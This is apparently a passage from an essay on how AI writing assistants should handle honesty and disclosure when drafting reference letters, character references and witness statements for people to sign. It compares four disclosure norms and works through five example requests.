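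One popular assistant may have drafted a third of the letters a committee reads, whereas the committee may never see two letters by the same ghostwriter. If that assistant calls every candidate "exceptional" by default, the word can't help the committee choose among them.

Askell and colleagues make a similar argument about Claude's own honesty. They write that because Claude talks to so many people, it is in "an unusually repeated game", where a dishonest act that seems justified in one case can damage trust in it everywhere. Drafting carries the same risk, because a committee that catches one invented incident has reason to doubt every letter the same assistant might have drafted, including those that referees checked carefully.

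But a developer can also improve millions of letters with one change. In the worked example, a candidate whose letter included a checkable incident had a 55% chance of being strong when drafts sometimes invented incidents. If half the letters came from an assistant that had stopped inventing them, the chance would rise to 61%, an improvement no single referee could achieve by being careful.

An assistant also has less chance than a ghostwriter to get to know the client. It may receive the same one-line request for a reference from a manager and from an employee posing as the manager. Refusing both would be unfair to the manager, and writing a page of ready-made praise for both would help the impostor. If the assistant asks what the signer has seen the employee do, the manager can answer in a minute and gets a better letter. The impostor can still lie, but has to invent the details without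 the assistant's help.

### Four norms for disclosure

However much an assistant says about disclosure, it shouldn't help a signer deny that she used it. It also shouldn't disclose her use without her knowledge, for example by hiding a note to the committee in the letter. OpenAI's 2025 rules barred the assistant from taking on the aim of enforcing laws or morality, such as by whistleblowing. The assistant should therefore influence disclosure only through what it tells the signer.

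The assistant could say nothing about disclosure unless the signer asks. She may have private reasons for needing help, such as dyslexia, and she probably knows the recipient better than the assistant does. Askell and colleagues list needless caveats and unrequested moralising among the habits that make Claude "more annoying and less useful". The disclosure penalty also falls on the signer, and sometimes on her student, not on the assistant that recommended disclosure. But the people with most reason to object to silence, such as the committee, aren't in the conversation and can't ask the assistant anything, while the supervisor has an interest in not asking. Signers who don't know to ask also get no help, such as a witness who has never heard of her court's practice note.

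A more helpful assistant would mention the recipient's rules where they exist. Askell and colleagues want Claude to volunteer information that a user would want, and a witness would certainly want to know that a court bans what she is about to do. Telling her is hardly moralising, since the assistant is only reporting somebody else's rule. But courts update their rules, and some rules are still only proposals, so an assistant relying on memory could frighten a witness in London with a ban that isn't in force. It should ask which court or university will receive the document, look up the current rule and show it to her. Even then, this norm doesn't help the recipient of an apology, or a committee whose university has no rule about references.

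The assistant could cover these cases by suggesting disclosure whenever the recipient probably assumes there was no such help and would rely less on the statement if told. The assistant can judge its own contribution well because it has both the notes and the draft, but it is less able to judge what a particular committee assumes.

Some evidence indicates that a suggestion from the assistant could change what signers do. In *Fears about AI-mediated communication are grounded in different expectations*, Purcell, Dong and colleagues (2023) asked 477 people in Britain how acceptable it was to use AI tools that alter a person's text, voice or video. Each participant rated both open and secret use, and the averages were 3.41 and 2.72 out of 5. When 765 Americans each rated only one kind of use, the gap was much smaller (57 against 54 out of 100) and only marginally significant. People seem to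 care about openness mainly when someone draws their attention to it, which the assistant's suggestion would do. These were opinions about tools in general, gathered when such tools were new, and they can't show how many signers would act on the suggestion.

The main objection is that the advice to disclose hurts the students of referees who follow it and helps the students of those who ignore it. Suppose half of referees use AI, as in one version of the worked example, and half of those disclose it. A student with a disclosed letter then has a 36% chance of being strong, down from 43% when nobody disclosed. For students with other warm letters, the chance rises from 43% to 47%, because fewer of those letters are AI drafts.

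Telling the committee who supplied and checked the facts can reduce that loss, because the 36% figure applies when the committee learns only that AI drafted the letter.

If the assistant decided whether to suggest disclosure by how many words it had changed, it could unfairly burden people who write in a second language or have a disability. A supervisor who writes in halting English might need every sentence rewritten, but if her notes are full, the committee loses little by not reading her original prose. The assistant should consider what the recipient would get wrong without the disclosure. Any disclosure it suggests should describe what the assistant did, but need not reveal why the writer needed help.

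Under the strictest norm, the assistant would always urge signers to disclose its help. It would not have to guess what recipients assume, and signers would know what to expect. This norm gives the absent recipient the most protection. If all the major assistants followed it, disclosure might also stop looking unusual and harm signers less. But if the assistant urged disclosure even after correcting a comma, signers would learn to ignore the advice, and a committee that received a disclosure with every letter would learn nothing from it. People with disabilities would have to keep rejecting advice to reveal that they had help.

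Urging is also more paternalistic than suggesting. The passages of the new Model Spec that Mowshowitz quotes allow GPT to raise considerations that a user has overlooked, such as the regret that might follow an angry email, but not to treat its prediction of what she will eventually decide as her decision. An assistant that keeps pressing a supervisor after she has said no comes close to doing that. A single suggestion is less open to the charge of paternalism. Askell and colleagues want Claude to respect a user's decisions about matters "within their own life and purview", but who gets a doctoral place is only partly within the supervisor's purview.

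An assistant should probably mention any rule that applies, suggest once that the signer disclose its help if that help is material, and then accept her answer. It should make the suggestion in its message to her rather than add a disclosure to the letter.

### Five requests

The table shows how an assistant would handle disclosure under each norm if it followed that norm and nothing else.

| Request | Say nothing unless asked | Mention the recipient's rules | Suggest disclosure where material | Always urge disclosure |
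|---|---|---|---|---|
| A supervisor's reference | Drafts it without comment | Reports any rule the programme has | Suggests a line if the committee may rely on the prose | Urges a line, even for spelling |
| A candidate's draft for a professor to sign | Drafts it without comment | Reports any ban on candidates drafting | Suggests telling the professor and the school | Urges telling both |
| A character reference for court | Drafts it without comment | Asks which court, then explains its rule | Suggests a line to the judge and a word to the lawyer | Urges both, even for spelling |
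| A witness statement where the court bars AI wording | Rewrites it, and the witness may sign a false declaration | Explains the ban | Suggests disclosing a breach it could have prevented | Urges the same disclosure |
| A reference for someone the signer never met | Drafts it without comment | Reports any rule that referees must know the candidate | Suggests saying where the facts came from | Urges a line about AI, which misses the main fault |

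A disclosure is testimony by the signer, so the content norms apply to it too. The assistant can't know whether the signer has checked the letter, so it should not include a sentence such as "I have checked every claim" in the draft by default. It should offer the sentence separately, for the signer to add once it is true.

When drafting the supervisor's reference letter, the assistant should ask its questions, write up the three facts and leave the assessment to her. If she adds that the student is among the best five she has taught, it can word that well. The committee may be reading the prose for signs of how well she knows him, so the assistant can reasonably suggest once that she include a note such as, "An AI assistant drafted this letter from my notes. The facts and the assessment are mine, and I have checked every claim."

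When a candidate asks for a letter that a professor will sign, the assistant can't question the professor, so it should include only facts the candidate can document and leave a marked space for the professor's assessment, much as Thomas and colleagues advised trainees to do. A list of facts might be better still, since the professor may be less tempted to sign it unread. If the candidate means to sign in the professor's name without asking, the assistant should decline. If the school allows candidates to draft, the candidate should tell the professor that AI was involved, because a professor who trusts the candidate may not think to check for invented details. It matters more to the school that the candidate supplied the material. The professor could write: "The candidate supplied the project details and drafted them with an AI assistant. I have checked them against my records, and the assessment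 is mine."

Before helping the neighbour write to a court about a man awaiting sentence, the assistant should tell her about that court's rules. In New South Wales, the rules would let it do little more than transcribe and spellcheck her letter. A court without such a rule might still wonder whose words it is reading, as Mossop did. When writing to such a court, the assistant can ask what she has seen the man do, put her story about the hospital trips in order, and avoid adding that he is a pillar of the community. It should suggest that she keep her original account and tell the man's lawyer about the help, so that the lawyer can answer if the judge asks. Her disclosure might read: "I told an AI assistant what I had seen, and it put my account in order. The events are from my own memory, and I have checked the letter."

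If a court bars AI wording in witness statements, an assistant should not rewrite a witness's statement, even if she asks. Disclosing the rewrite would only tell the court that she had broken the rule. The assistant can explain the ban and offer whatever help the court allows, such as transcribing her dictation. If she wants help remembering the order of events, it should only ask questions like "What happened next?" and not suggest answers. If it has already rephrased a paragraph for her, it should tell her to go back to her own version and speak to her lawyer. If the court prescribes a declaration, she should use it. Otherwise, she could write: "I wrote this statement from memory. Software transcribed my dictation and corrected the spelling, and I have checked the result."

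In the last request, a head of department wants a warm reference for a student she has never met. Disclosing that an AI helped with the letter would not correct its main falsehood, that she knows the student. The assistant should ask how she knows what she wants to say. If a colleague told her, the draft should credit that colleague. The assistant should refuse to write "I have been impressed by her work" unless the head has read some of it. The letter could read: "I have not worked with the candidate. Dr Osei, who supervised her for a year, supplied these facts and has checked this letter, which an AI assistant drafted." If nobody in the department can supply such facts, the assistant can help her write a short, kind note declining the request.
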